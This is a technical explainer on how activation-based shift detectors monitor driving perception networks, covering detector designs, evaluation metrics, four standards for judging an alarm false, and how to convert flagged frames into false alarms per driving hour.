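# False-alarm rates of activation-based shift detectors on naturalistic driving data

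## How a detector turns network activations into an alarm

An activation-based shift detector in an automated driving system reads the internal values of a neural network and raises an alarm when they look unlike the values the network produced on familiar driving. The network is usually the perception network, which finds cars, pedestrians and lane markings in camera or lidar data. A perception network returns an answer for every frame, however strange, and can be confident when it is wrong. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks on handwritten digits and then fed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks classified about 4,000 of the pictures as digits with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

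An alarm lets the rest of the system slow the vehicle or hand control to a driver. A false alarm is one raised when the perception network was fit for the driving conditions and no response was needed. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms per hour of driving.

The vehicle has no ground truth to check its perception network against. If the network reports a cyclist behind a van, nothing on board can confirm that the cyclist is really there. Engineers can only check the network indirectly, by comparing two sensors, applying known physics, looking for objects that flicker in and out between frames, or inspecting how the network reached its answer. Shift detectors use the last approach.

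### From a camera frame to a flagged frame

A camera frame enters the network as a grid of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and applies a non-linear function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that frame. If the chosen layer has $d$ units, it represents the frame as a list of $d$ numbers, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_d)$, and the detector uses only that list.

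A detector's designer must choose which layers to read. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, read layers close to the output, assuming that activations there are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, found that earlier layers often separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures better than the last one did, and used a weighted sum of scores from several layers. They also averaged each feature over all positions in the image, which keeps the list of activations short. This is a drawback for driving because a small object far down the road fills few positions and barely changes the average.

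The detector then reduces the list to one number, the score $S(x)$ for frame $x$, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for such detectors, defines the frame as shifted if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and as familiar otherwise. The detector flags each shifted frame, and a run of flagged frames close together in time makes one alarm.

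*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) describes a common way to set the threshold $\lambda$. The engineer chooses the share $\alpha$ of ordinary inputs that the application can tolerate flagging, for example 0.01, then runs the detector on a large set of ordinary inputs and picks the threshold that flags no more than that share. With 10,000 familiar frames and $\alpha = 0.01$, $\lambda$ is the hundredth-highest score. These frames should be separate from those used to fit the detector, because almost any detector performs well on the data it was fitted to. The 1% rate carries over only to driving that resembles the 10,000 frames. If they all come from July, the rate may not hold in November.

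### The min-max monitor

The simplest detector in common use stores, for every unit, the lowest and the highest activation over the reference set, the recorded frames that define what counts as familiar:

$$L_j = \min_{r} a_j(r), \qquad U_j = \max_{r} a_j(r),$$

where $r$ runs over the reference frames. It flags a new frame $x$ if at least one unit has $a_j(x) < L_j$ or $a_j(x) > U_j$. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, gives the algorithm in this form. To fit it into the scheme of score and threshold, take the score to be the number of units out of range and set the threshold at one.

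Suppose the layer has three units and the reference set has only four frames.

| Reference frame | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Lowest | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Highest | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The monitor flags a new frame X with activations (7.5, 6, 2) because unit 1 is above 7. It does not flag a new frame Y with activations (7, 2, 2) because every value is within its range, though barely.

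The ranges enclose all reference frames, so the monitor never flags a frame it was built on. Henzinger and colleagues prove this and count it as a strength, but it also means that a false-alarm rate of zero on the reference set is no evidence of how well the monitor works. Adding reference frames can widen the ranges but never narrow them, and wider ranges reduce both false and correct alarms. A single reference frame with a glitch permanently widens some ranges.

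Designers commonly adjust the monitor in two ways. The first widens each range by a margin $\delta$ at both ends. With $\delta = 0.5$, frame X passes because 7.5 no longer exceeds the upper limit. The second tightens the monitor by replacing one large box, which can include a lot of empty space between groups of familiar frames, with several smaller ones. Henzinger and colleagues sort the reference activations for each class into clusters and build a box around each cluster. They report that this substantially improved precision.

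### The distance detector

Frame Y ought to look odd. In the reference set units 1 and 2 mostly rise and fall together, and no reference frame has one at its highest and the other at its lowest. A detector that checks each unit separately cannot pick this up. The distance detector can, because it also stores how the units vary together. It fits a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to the reference activations and scores a frame by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

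$$D^2(x) = (a(x) - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (a(x) - \mu),$$

which is an ordinary squared distance after rescaling, so that a step in a direction where familiar frames vary a lot counts for little and a step in a direction where they hardly vary counts for much.

For the four frames above, the mean is (5, 4, 2). Dividing by the number of frames, units 1 and 2 each have variance 2.5 and share a covariance of 1.5, while unit 3 has variance 1 and no covariance with the others. Inverting the matrix gives

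$$D^2 = 0.625\,u_1^2 + 0.625\,u_2^2 - 0.75\,u_1 u_2 + u_3^2,$$

where $u_j$ is the unit's deviation from its mean. Frame Y deviates by (2, −2, 0), so its score is 2.5 + 2.5 + 3 = 8. Frame X deviates by (2.5, 2, 0) and scores 3.91 + 2.5 − 3.75, or about 2.66. Each of the four reference frames scores exactly 3, which is an accident of having four frames and three units. Frame X is therefore closer to the mean than any frame the detector was fitted on.

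With a threshold of 7.81 the distance detector flags Y and passes X, the reverse of what the min-max monitor did.

The threshold is 7.81 because 5% of familiar frames would score above it if familiar activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with exactly this mean and covariance. If they don't, the false-alarm rate can differ from 5%. Cheng and colleagues object to assuming Gaussian activations and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. Its version for several units guarantees only that at most 3/7.81, or 38%, of familiar frames score above the threshold. The actual rate for a real network is somewhere below that and can be measured on held-out familiar frames.

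Lee and colleagues, who popularized the distance for this purpose, used one mean per object class and a covariance shared by all classes, and scored an image by its distance to the nearest class mean. A driving frame contains many objects and has no single class, so the version with one mean is the natural starting point there. A Gaussian mixture is more flexible because it fits several means and covariances; with one component, it ranks frames exactly as $D^2$ does. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) compared it with four other methods on street images in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They fitted the mixture to the activations of a separate, general-purpose image network running alongside the perception network, because a supplier may not give access to the perception network's internals.

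### Kinds of shift, and the data that stand in for them

A covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$, the distribution of inputs, while $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels given an input, stays fixed (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*). Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. A semantic shift occurs when kinds of object appear that were absent from the training labels, such as a mattress on the road for a network that learned only road users and street furniture.

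Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift, and therefore about what counts as an error. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because the network should still recognise the dog, and in the fuller version of their benchmark, flagging the picture is a mistake. Keser and colleagues want fog and darkness flagged along with unknown objects, so by their standard an alarm on a foggy street is correct, while by Zhang and colleagues' standard it is a false positive. Hodge and colleagues add that an input can be unfamiliar to the network, such as a rare but legal traffic sign, and still lie within the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, light and speeds for which the system is specified.

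Real shifts are hard to collect, so most tests use substitutes. Some researchers apply a synthetic corruption, such as added fog, rain or lens flare, to images they already have. This gives them control over the shift. Foggy Cityscapes, for example, adds computed fog to an existing street dataset at several densities. Others use a dataset swap, treating one dataset as familiar and another as shifted. Lee and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, and treated photographs of house numbers as shifted. A swap is easy to set up, but the two datasets differ in camera, country, resolution and image processing as well as content, and a detector may separate them by any of these differences.

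Naturalistic driving data are recordings of ordinary traffic, with no staged events and no frames picked for being unusual. Most public driving datasets meet that description only in part. Four of them come up again and again:

- Cityscapes has street scenes from cities mostly in Germany, in daylight and fair weather, with a class label on every pixel of its 5,000 finely annotated images.
- BDD100K has 100,000 dashcam clips of about 40 seconds each from roads in the United States, by day and night and in mixed weather.
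- nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, with camera, lidar and radar. Its makers picked the scenes for interest, so busy traffic and rare objects are over-represented.
- ACDC has street images from real fog, night, rain and snow.

Keser and colleagues fitted their detectors on Cityscapes training images, then tested them on the Cityscapes validation images as familiar data and on shifted datasets including ACDC.

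### True and false positives, and two meanings of FPR95

Researchers evaluate a detector by running it on a familiar set and a shifted set of frames. Shifted frames are the positive class, so the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of shifted frames that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of familiar frames that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

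The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen shifted frame scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so a detector with no information gets 50% (*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, 2018). The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, but a vehicle runs at one threshold, and the detector with the highest AUROC may not be the best one there. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on agents trained by trial and error, the detector with the highest AUROC also had the lowest FPR at 95% TPR for eight of nine kinds of injected anomaly. For the ninth, a detector with a worse AUROC had a lower FPR.

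FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate, but papers differ on which inputs count as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat shifted inputs as the positives and lower the threshold until the detector catches 95% of them. Their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags by mistake. The 2018 and 2026 works just named do the same. Keser and colleagues treat familiar images as the positives and set the threshold so that 95% of them pass. Their FPR95 is the share of shifted images that also pass, which makes it a miss rate. The convention of treating familiar inputs as positives goes back at least to *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and is still used in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

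The gap between the two can be large. Suppose scores are Gaussian for both kinds of frame, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for familiar frames and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for shifted frames. The AUROC is then 0.91 whichever class is treated as positive.

| | Shifted frames as positives (Zhang and colleagues) | Familiar frames as positives (Keser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the score | −0.29 | 1.64 |
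| Shifted frames flagged | 95% | 75% |
| Familiar frames flagged | 61% | 5% |
| Published FPR95 | 61% | 25% |

The two figures would agree if both groups of scores had the same spread. They differ here because the shifted scores are more scattered, as one would expect of a test set that mixes thin mist with dense fog. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, noticed the problem while testing a classifier for an autonomous ferry. They found that papers in the field cite one another while switching between the two methods without explanation, and proposed writing FPR95 with a subscript for the positive class.

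Neither version of FPR95 is ideal for judging false alarms. When shifted inputs are the positives, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs falsely flagged, but its threshold can't be set without a sample of the shifts to come. When familiar images are the positives, the threshold needs only familiar data, but the detector flags 5% of familiar frames by construction, however good it is. Lee and colleagues' best result on the house-number test, a true negative rate of 96.42% at 95% TPR, is of this second kind. The detector accepted 3.58% of the house numbers, which is its FPR95, and rejected 5% of the familiar images. On a camera running at ten frames a second, flagging 5% of frames means 1,800 flagged frames an hour.

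## Deciding which alarms are false

If a detector flags 5% of familiar frames, or 1,800 an hour, some of those alarms may be justified because the network had missed a car, as an engineer might find by replaying the recordings. Counting false alarms therefore requires a standard for calling an alarm false. Four are in use, and the same alarm can be false by one standard but not by another.

### Four standards

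By the familiarity standard, an alarm is false if the frame came from the same distribution as the training data. Most benchmarks use this standard because they can label each frame by the dataset it came from, without manual annotation. But nobody can say where a distribution of images ends. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) points out that even a dataset's own test images lie outside the region its training images span, so only the training images are indisputably familiar. Activation-based detectors also don't test for familiarity directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this causes errors no tuning can remove, since an unfamiliar input can produce ordinary activations.

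By the ODD standard, an alarm is false if the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. A reviewer can often check this with a map, a clock and a weather record. But the ODD describes conditions in human terms, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes that description from the distribution of pixels from the cameras. For example, "daylight, dry road" covers both a clear noon and a sun shining straight into the lens, though the images differ greatly.

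By the output standard, an alarm is false if the network's output on the frame was good enough. To apply this standard, the reviewer must know what was on the road and have a written limit on how wrong the output may be. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) gives a usable example for a lidar network that finds road users. It checks only the zone up to 50 m ahead of the vehicle and 5.5 m to either side, and counts the frame as an error if any road user in that zone has no prediction of the right kind within 3 m.

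By the driving standard, an alarm is false if no change in driving was needed, regardless of the network's output. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) support this standard in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained a small network to push the cart left or right, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass so the network received states unlike those in training. In many settings, the states became far less likely under the training distribution while the pole stayed safely upright. They conclude that detecting unfamiliar inputs and monitoring safety are separate goals. Their monitor, which predicts collisions, assumes that the obstacles' positions are known without error. On the road, the perception network estimates those positions, so the driving standard is easier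 to apply to a recording than in a moving car.

### The same six alarms under each standard

Suppose a self-driving car operates on motorways. Its ODD covers day and night and both dry and wet roads, but excludes roadworks. The detector's reference set was collected on these motorways over one summer and includes many sunsets but no rain after dark. The detector's alarms over the following winter include the six below.

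| Cause of the alarm | What the network did | Familiarity | ODD | Output | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted lane lines | Found the lines | Unclear | False | False | False |
| Temporary yellow lines at roadworks | Followed the yellow lines, correctly | Justified | Justified | False | False |
| Low sun | Missed a braking car 40 m ahead | False | False | Justified | Justified |
| Wet road at night | Took a reflection for a vehicle in its own lane, for two frames | Justified | False | Justified | False |
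| Car model launched after training | Reported a car | Justified | False | False | False |
| Overturned lorry across the lane | Reported nothing | Justified | False | Justified | Justified |

On the same recordings, five of the six alarms are false under the ODD standard, and one or two are false under the familiarity standard. The alarm for the repainted lines is hard to classify under the familiarity standard because the reference set contains fresh paint on other stretches of road but not on this one, and the standard has no rule for how similar a scene must be to count as familiar. The alarm for the new car model is also debatable, because benchmarks in the style of *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) count a known kind of object as familiar even when its appearance has changed, which would make the alarm false.

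The alarm on the wet road is correct under the output standard, because the network was wrong, but false under the driving standard. The planning software ignores objects that appear for only two frames, so the car drove on as it should have.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives an overturned truck as an example of a known object in an unusual relation to its surroundings. A vehicle that encounters one may still be within its ODD if the ODD is defined only by roads, weather, light and speed. If the network had reported the truck in the right place, the alarm would be false under the output standard. Under the driving standard, the verdict on the alarm would then depend on whether a "change in driving" includes braking that the planner would have done anyway.

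### The case for judging by errors

Guérin and colleagues argue for the output standard. They write the set of inputs on which a network is correct, its model scope, as

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the true one. A perfect monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside this set. A perfect familiarity detector would do something else, because networks get many unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong.

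Their example is a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes and gets 93.7% of the original test pictures right. As they brighten the pictures in three steps, its accuracy falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. These figures don't show where the pictures stop being familiar. Suppose an evaluator takes 1,000 original pictures and 1,000 pictures at the middle brightness, calls the bright ones shifted, and has a perfect familiarity detector. The detector flags all the bright pictures, but the network got 552 of them right, so 55% of the flags are false by the output standard. The detector also misses the network's 63 errors on the original pictures.

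To test how general this is, they treated three picture datasets as familiar and paired each with nine shifted sets. Three of the nine contained other kinds of object, three had changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and three used adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to make a network fail. Using two networks for each pairing gave 54 scenarios. They first simulated a perfect familiarity detector from the known labels. For new kinds of object, the median share of network errors it caught was below 93%, and it rejected no correct predictions, because a network cannot be right about something it has no label for. For altered pictures and attacks, it caught a smaller share of errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

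They then compared six real monitors, among them the Mahalanobis distance and Henzinger and colleagues' box monitor. The ranking depended on whether the monitors had to detect errors or shifted pictures. The box monitor clearly caught the most errors, but it did not stand out at detecting shifted pictures. An engineer who picks a detector from a familiarity benchmark can therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

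In one last experiment, Guérin and colleagues rebuilt the box monitor after removing misclassified training pictures from its reference set. The network had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. The monitor's average recall of errors across all scenarios rose from 0.75 to 0.77, and its average precision stayed at about 0.68, so it still rejected roughly one correct prediction for every two errors it caught.

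All of this concerns small images with one label each, where a prediction is clearly right or wrong. A driving frame may contain thirty objects, and a network that finds 29 of them is wrong by the strictest standard but adequate if the one it missed is a parked van 150 m away.

### When a correct output is luck

A network can classify a picture correctly by guessing. At the highest brightness the picture network still classified 37.9% of the pictures correctly, but few people would call it fit for such pictures. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) uses this point to argue against the view that networks should cope with every change in appearance. Some changes destroy the information that a prediction needs, yet the network may still answer with high confidence, and that answer should be discarded. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023)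 likewise argues that a network's output is no longer reliable outside the training domain, and that the car's system should then switch to a redundant branch or to an emergency mode that ends the automated drive.

Suppose low sun causes three seconds of glare, the detector flags every frame, and the network detects the car ahead in half of them. A reviewer who judges each frame separately would call half the flags justified and half false, although neither the glare nor the network's ability changed.

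Taken further, the argument that a correct output on an unfamiliar frame could be luck would mean that no alarm on such a frame is ever false. It would excuse many alarms, since *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that detectors reject many altered images that networks classify correctly. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) takes a middle position, that a detector should let through altered images on which the network is reliable.

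An engineer can measure a network's reliability over many frames, but not from one. Guérin and colleagues briefly mention a definition that uses such a measurement, in which a set of images is out-of-distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a limit chosen by the user. They don't adopt it because they wanted to judge single images. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) similarly requires the builder to show that the network's error rate stays below a stated limit on inputs the detector accepts.

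### What recent safety work takes as the target

Recent work on safety assurance has mostly moved away from using familiarity as the criterion. Hodge and colleagues criticise authors who treat "out-of-distribution" and "unsafe" as equivalent, since a system can handle an unknown situation safely. They add that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, assumes a particular ODD, so nobody can guarantee safety outside it. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors as two tasks and assesses them together.

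*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to organize the standards. It divides monitors into three types. An ODD monitor checks operating conditions, often with other sensors. An out-of-distribution monitor, in the paper's narrower sense, checks only whether the input data resemble the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor examines what the network does with the input. Activation-based detectors belong to this last type even when their developers call them out-of-distribution detectors, because unusual activations may come from an unusual input or from the network misreading the input, and the detector cannot distinguish the two. The paper concludes that engineers should always judge such detectors by whether the network's predictions were correct.

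One test used a network that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 computer-generated images. A box monitor on its activations rejected 10.6% of the images, made up of 4.0% on which the network was wrong and 6.6% on which it was right. By the output standard, which counts an alarm as false when the network was right, about six in ten of the monitor's alarms were false.

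Their ODD monitor rejected every image taken from outside a permitted approach cone, 20.5% of the total. The network was right on 78% of those images, against 80% of the images inside the cone, so leaving the cone hardly affected it. The framework excludes correct outputs outside the ODD from the model scope, on the grounds that such images should never reach the network, so under the framework none of these alarms are false. The metric that Dario and colleagues use counts every rejected correct output as lost availability, and by that measure 78% of the alarms are false.

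Yatbaz and colleagues applied the output standard to 6,019 lidar frames from the nuScenes driving dataset, 15% of which contained an error in the zone described above. One method they tested is a shift detector in the sense used here. It scores a frame by its distance from the 50 nearest frames in a reference set of error-free frames. At a threshold that caught 95% of the error frames, it also flagged 87.4% of the error-free ones. Their best monitor, which they trained on labelled errors and gave a short history of frames, flagged 75.9% of error-free frames at the same detection rate. With the threshold set to catch only half the error frames, that monitor still flagged 23.9% of the error-free ones. The output standard is the right one for an activation-based detector, but a builder who adopts it should expect worse figures than familiarity benchmarks give.

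### A rule for labelling one alarm

The reviewer needs a recording that runs from a few seconds before the alarm to a few seconds after it. The reviewer also needs the operational design domain (ODD) and a tolerance that states which perception errors matter and in what zone around the vehicle, both written beforehand.

1. Was the vehicle outside its ODD during the alarm? If so, the alarm is justified, even if every output was correct. Record it separately as an ODD exit.
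2. If it was inside, did the network miss, misplace or invent anything beyond the tolerance? If so, the alarm is justified, even if nothing came of the error.
3. If the output was good enough, did the situation still call for a response that the driving system was not already making? If so, the alarm is justified.
4. If none was needed, how does the network do on other frames recorded in the same condition? If its error rate there is above an agreed limit, the alarm is justified and the correct output was partly luck. If the rate is within the limit, the alarm is false. If there are too few frames to tell, label the alarm undetermined and report such alarms alongside the false ones.

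An alarm outside the ODD is not false just because the network's output was correct, since the engineers had already declined to vouch for the network on those roads or in that weather. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) includes a definition that covers inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", and ODD exits fall under the second case. Recording these exits separately matters because a map or a rain sensor might have caught them more easily, and because an activation detector should not get much credit for noticing roadworks.

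The rule counts an alarm as justified even if the error was harmless, because the harm depends on the traffic at that moment. The phantom vehicle on the wet road lasted two frames. If it had lasted ten, the car might have braked hard in front of a lorry.

Two of the six alarms, those for the repainted lines and the new car model, are false under the rule, provided that the network also handles other frames of fresh paint and of that model. The yellow lines are an ODD exit. The network made an error that mattered on each of the other three.

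People still have to decide the zone, the ODD and what counts as the same condition. At 130 km/h a car covers 50 m in 1.4 seconds, so the limits in *TRIM* would leave out errors that matter on a motorway. Reviewers interpret ODD terms such as "light rain" differently, and a team that may reword its ODD after seeing the alarms can turn false alarms into justified ones at will. A condition such as "wet" may be too broad and hide a failure that occurs only at night, while "wet, at night, with oncoming headlights" may leave only a dozen frames to judge by.

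Alarms that coincide with errors by chance are harder to deal with. In the nuScenes test, 15% of frames contain an error. If errors were independent across frames, a stretch of ten frames would contain at least one about 80% of the time. Real errors cluster, so the true figure is lower, but a detector that raised long alarms at random would still look justified quite often. To correct for this, the reviewer can ask the same questions about equally long stretches where the detector raised no alarm, and compare the share of stretches in each group that would justify one.

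## Measuring false alarms per driving hour

The labelling rule sorts alarms into justified and false ones. To get a rate, an engineer must also count the alarms and the hours, but papers on shift detectors usually report only the share of frames that the detector flags. One formula links the two:

$$\text{alarms per hour} = \frac{3600 \times f \times p}{L}$$

Here $f$ is the number of frames per second, $p$ is the share of all frames that the detector flags, and $L$ is the mean number of flagged frames per alarm. For false alarms alone, $p$ and $L$ should be computed only from false alarms.

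A camera running at ten frames a second records 36,000 frames an hour, so the 5% in the earlier example is 1,800 flagged frames, and 1% is 360. If the average alarm lasts 20 flagged frames, or two seconds, then 360 flagged frames make 18 alarms an hour.

The formula also gives the share of frames a detector may flag for a target alarm rate. For example, if the target is one alarm in eight hours, about one per working day, and each alarm lasts 20 frames, the detector may flag only 2.5 frames an hour, or about 0.007% of all frames. A threshold set on 10,000 held-out frames can't reliably achieve this, because on average fewer than one of those frames should score above it.

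$L$ has to be measured from the recordings. If two detectors each flag 1% of frames, one that flags isolated single frames raises 360 alarms an hour, while one that alarms for ten seconds at every tunnel raises 3.6.

Leaving out the division by $L$ can produce impossible alarm rates. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), which tests detectors of unusual events in surveillance video, reports a median of about 31,931 false alarms per hour at ten frames a second. Two separate alarms need at least one unflagged frame between them, so an hour at that frame rate can hold at most 18,000 alarms. The figure must therefore be a count of flagged frames. A detector that flags nearly nine in ten frames is still useless, but an operator would experience a few very long alarms.

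Other units can mislead too. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tests alarms meant to predict when a driver will take over from an assistance system. At one setting, the alarm went off in 5.3% of the short time steps that should have been quiet, but in 10.0% of the longer windows, because a false alarm in one step makes the whole window count as a false alarm. The paper warns that neither figure is a rate per driving hour.

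### How the merging gap changes the count

Flagged frames seldom come in unbroken runs. In glare, the score may exceed the threshold for six frames, drop below it for three and then exceed it again. The engineer has to decide how long a gap must be before the next flagged frame counts as a new alarm. Suppose a detector running at ten frames a second flags frames 100–105, 109–116 and 131–136, 20 frames in all. The last column below assumes that this stretch is typical and that the detector flags 1% of frames overall.

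| Longest gap merged | Alarms in this stretch | Flagged frames per alarm | Alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6.7 | 54 |
| 0.5 s | 2 | 10 | 36 |
| 2 s | 1 | 20 | 18 |

Every row uses the same detector, threshold and recording, so a published rate means little unless the gap is reported with it. In the last row the alarm spans 37 frames, but $L$ is 20 because only 20 of them are flagged. Using 37 in the formula would give fewer than ten alarms an hour.

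The minimum gap between separate alarm events should depend on what the vehicle does when the detector raises an alarm. If an alarm slows the car for five seconds, a second run of flagged frames three seconds later adds no new event, so five seconds is a sensible gap. If an alarm hands control to the driver, the gap should be at least as long as the driver usually keeps control. The engineer should choose the gap before the test and state it in seconds, because five frames last half a second at ten frames a second but 2.5 seconds at two. Counting again with half and double the gap is also useful. If the false-alarm rate changes a lot, it largely reflects the choice of gap.

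Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *BATON* when they counted how often drivers switch driving assistance on and off in everyday traffic. Before counting, they removed short unstable episodes and merged neighbouring segments in the same state, so that a flickering signal would not be counted as several switches.

A long merge gap can make a bad detector look good. If the engineer merges flagged frames up to a minute apart, a detector that flags at least one frame every minute raises only one alarm per drive. The share of driving time spent in alarm reveals this problem, so it should be reported alongside the alarm count.

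### Several cameras

The cars that recorded nuScenes carry six cameras. If each camera has its own detector and each detector raises 18 alarms an hour, the vehicle has 18 alarms an hour when all six always go off together, as they might in heavy rain, and 108 when they never coincide. Low sun, which reaches one or two lenses, falls in between. To count correctly, the engineer treats the vehicle as in alarm whenever any camera's detector is, and applies the merging gap to that combined signal.

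More cameras also make the target harder to meet. If a vehicle has six cameras whose alarms never coincide, each camera can raise only one alarm in 48 hours to keep the vehicle's total at one in eight hours. That means flagging about 0.0012% of the camera's frames. The rate must be calculated per driving hour, because dividing by camera-hours would make it look six times lower.

### Splitting the recordings by drive, place and date

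The measurement starts with dividing the recordings into a reference set, a set for choosing the threshold and a test set. Splitting individual frames at random instead would often leave a test frame with a near copy in the reference set, because at 50 km/h and ten frames a second the car moves only 1.4 m between frames. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) reports interviews with engineers in the car industry, one of whom describes making this mistake by pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation.

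Keeping each drive whole removes the near copies, but two drives can still pass the same place. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) proposes geographic splits for nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, because the same places recur in their training and test parts. These splits cut a recording in two where it crosses a boundary. As a further check, the paper removes test samples within 60 m of a training sample. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review, notes that the measured performance of mapping networks dropped significantly under such splits. Mapping networks can memorize the layout of a street, so a geographic split may lower their performance more than a shift detector's. But a detector whose reference set includes a street will probably also raise fewer alarms there.

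Drives on the same day share their weather, the height of the sun and the dirt on the lens, so the date should differ as well.

How strictly to separate training and test data depends on where the vehicle will drive. A shuttle that runs on one mapped route should be tested on that route in later months, while a car sold across a whole country should also be tested in new places. *1 Year, 1000km* (Maddern, Pascoe and colleagues) describes the Oxford RobotCar dataset, which fits the first case. One car drove a 10 km route through central Oxford more than 100 times between May 2014 and December 2015. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes the Waymo Open Dataset, which is closer to the second case because its test scenes come from an area kept out of training.

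With enough drives, a builder can measure the false-alarm rate separately for new dates on old roads and for old dates on new roads. Comparing the two rates shows whether the alarms come mainly from the season or from the place.

### Freezing the detector, replaying the drives and labelling the alarms

After setting the threshold on the second group of drives, the engineer freezes everything that affects the count: the network's weights, the layers the detector uses, the reference set, the threshold and the merging gap. The engineer then runs the detector on the test drives.

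The same threshold can produce a very different alarm rate on new recordings. *RESCUE* (2026) studies monitors that decide when to stop a robot. One type of monitor, with a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms on validation data, had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% on new episodes, averaged over three training runs. The thresholds in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* stayed much closer to their target of 2% of windows, with alarms in 2.3% of 1,268 windows from held-out groups. An engineer can find out which case applies only by testing a fixed threshold on new recordings.

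The replay should run each test drive from beginning to end at the full frame rate. Many datasets have labels on only some frames. In nuScenes, the cameras take 12 frames a second, but annotators labelled only two of them. If the replay used only the labelled frames, an alarm lasting 0.3 seconds would fall entirely between two of them 40% of the time, and otherwise the engineer couldn't tell it from an alarm lasting 0.9 seconds. Yatbaz and colleagues needed labels to know when the lidar network had missed something, so they worked at two frames a second. Their 6,019 test frames cover 50 minutes of driving.

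Engineers have long tested collision warnings by replaying recorded drives. McLaughlin (2007), in *Analytic Assessment of Collision Avoidance Systems and Driver Dynamic Performance*, ran software models of three warning algorithms on recordings of 24 miles of normal driving, from three trips by three drivers, and counted the alerts. The most sensitive algorithms gave almost one alert per mile and the least sensitive about one per ten miles, which is only two or three alerts in the whole sample. McLaughlin claimed only order-of-magnitude accuracy, and stopped testing because even the lowest rate was too high for an effective warning. A test this short can show that a detector gives too many false alarms, but it is too small to confirm that a detector's rate is acceptably low.

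Next, a reviewer labels each alarm using the rule from the previous section, without seeing the detector's score, because a reviewer who knows the score was far past the threshold may look harder for something wrong in the scene.

When there are too many alarms to review, researchers can estimate the false-alarm rate for each type of alarm by multiplying how often it goes off by the share of false alarms in a sample. *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance*, by Svenson, Grove and colleagues, reports 885,241 collision and lane warnings in 85,000 hours of trucks making their normal deliveries. Svenson and colleagues reviewed about 6,000 of these, including all the most urgent ones and a random sample of each common type, using video of the road and recorded speeds and distances. One manufacturer's warning about stationary objects went off 0.23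 times an hour, and 98% of the 227 reviewed were false, which makes about 0.225 false alarms an hour.

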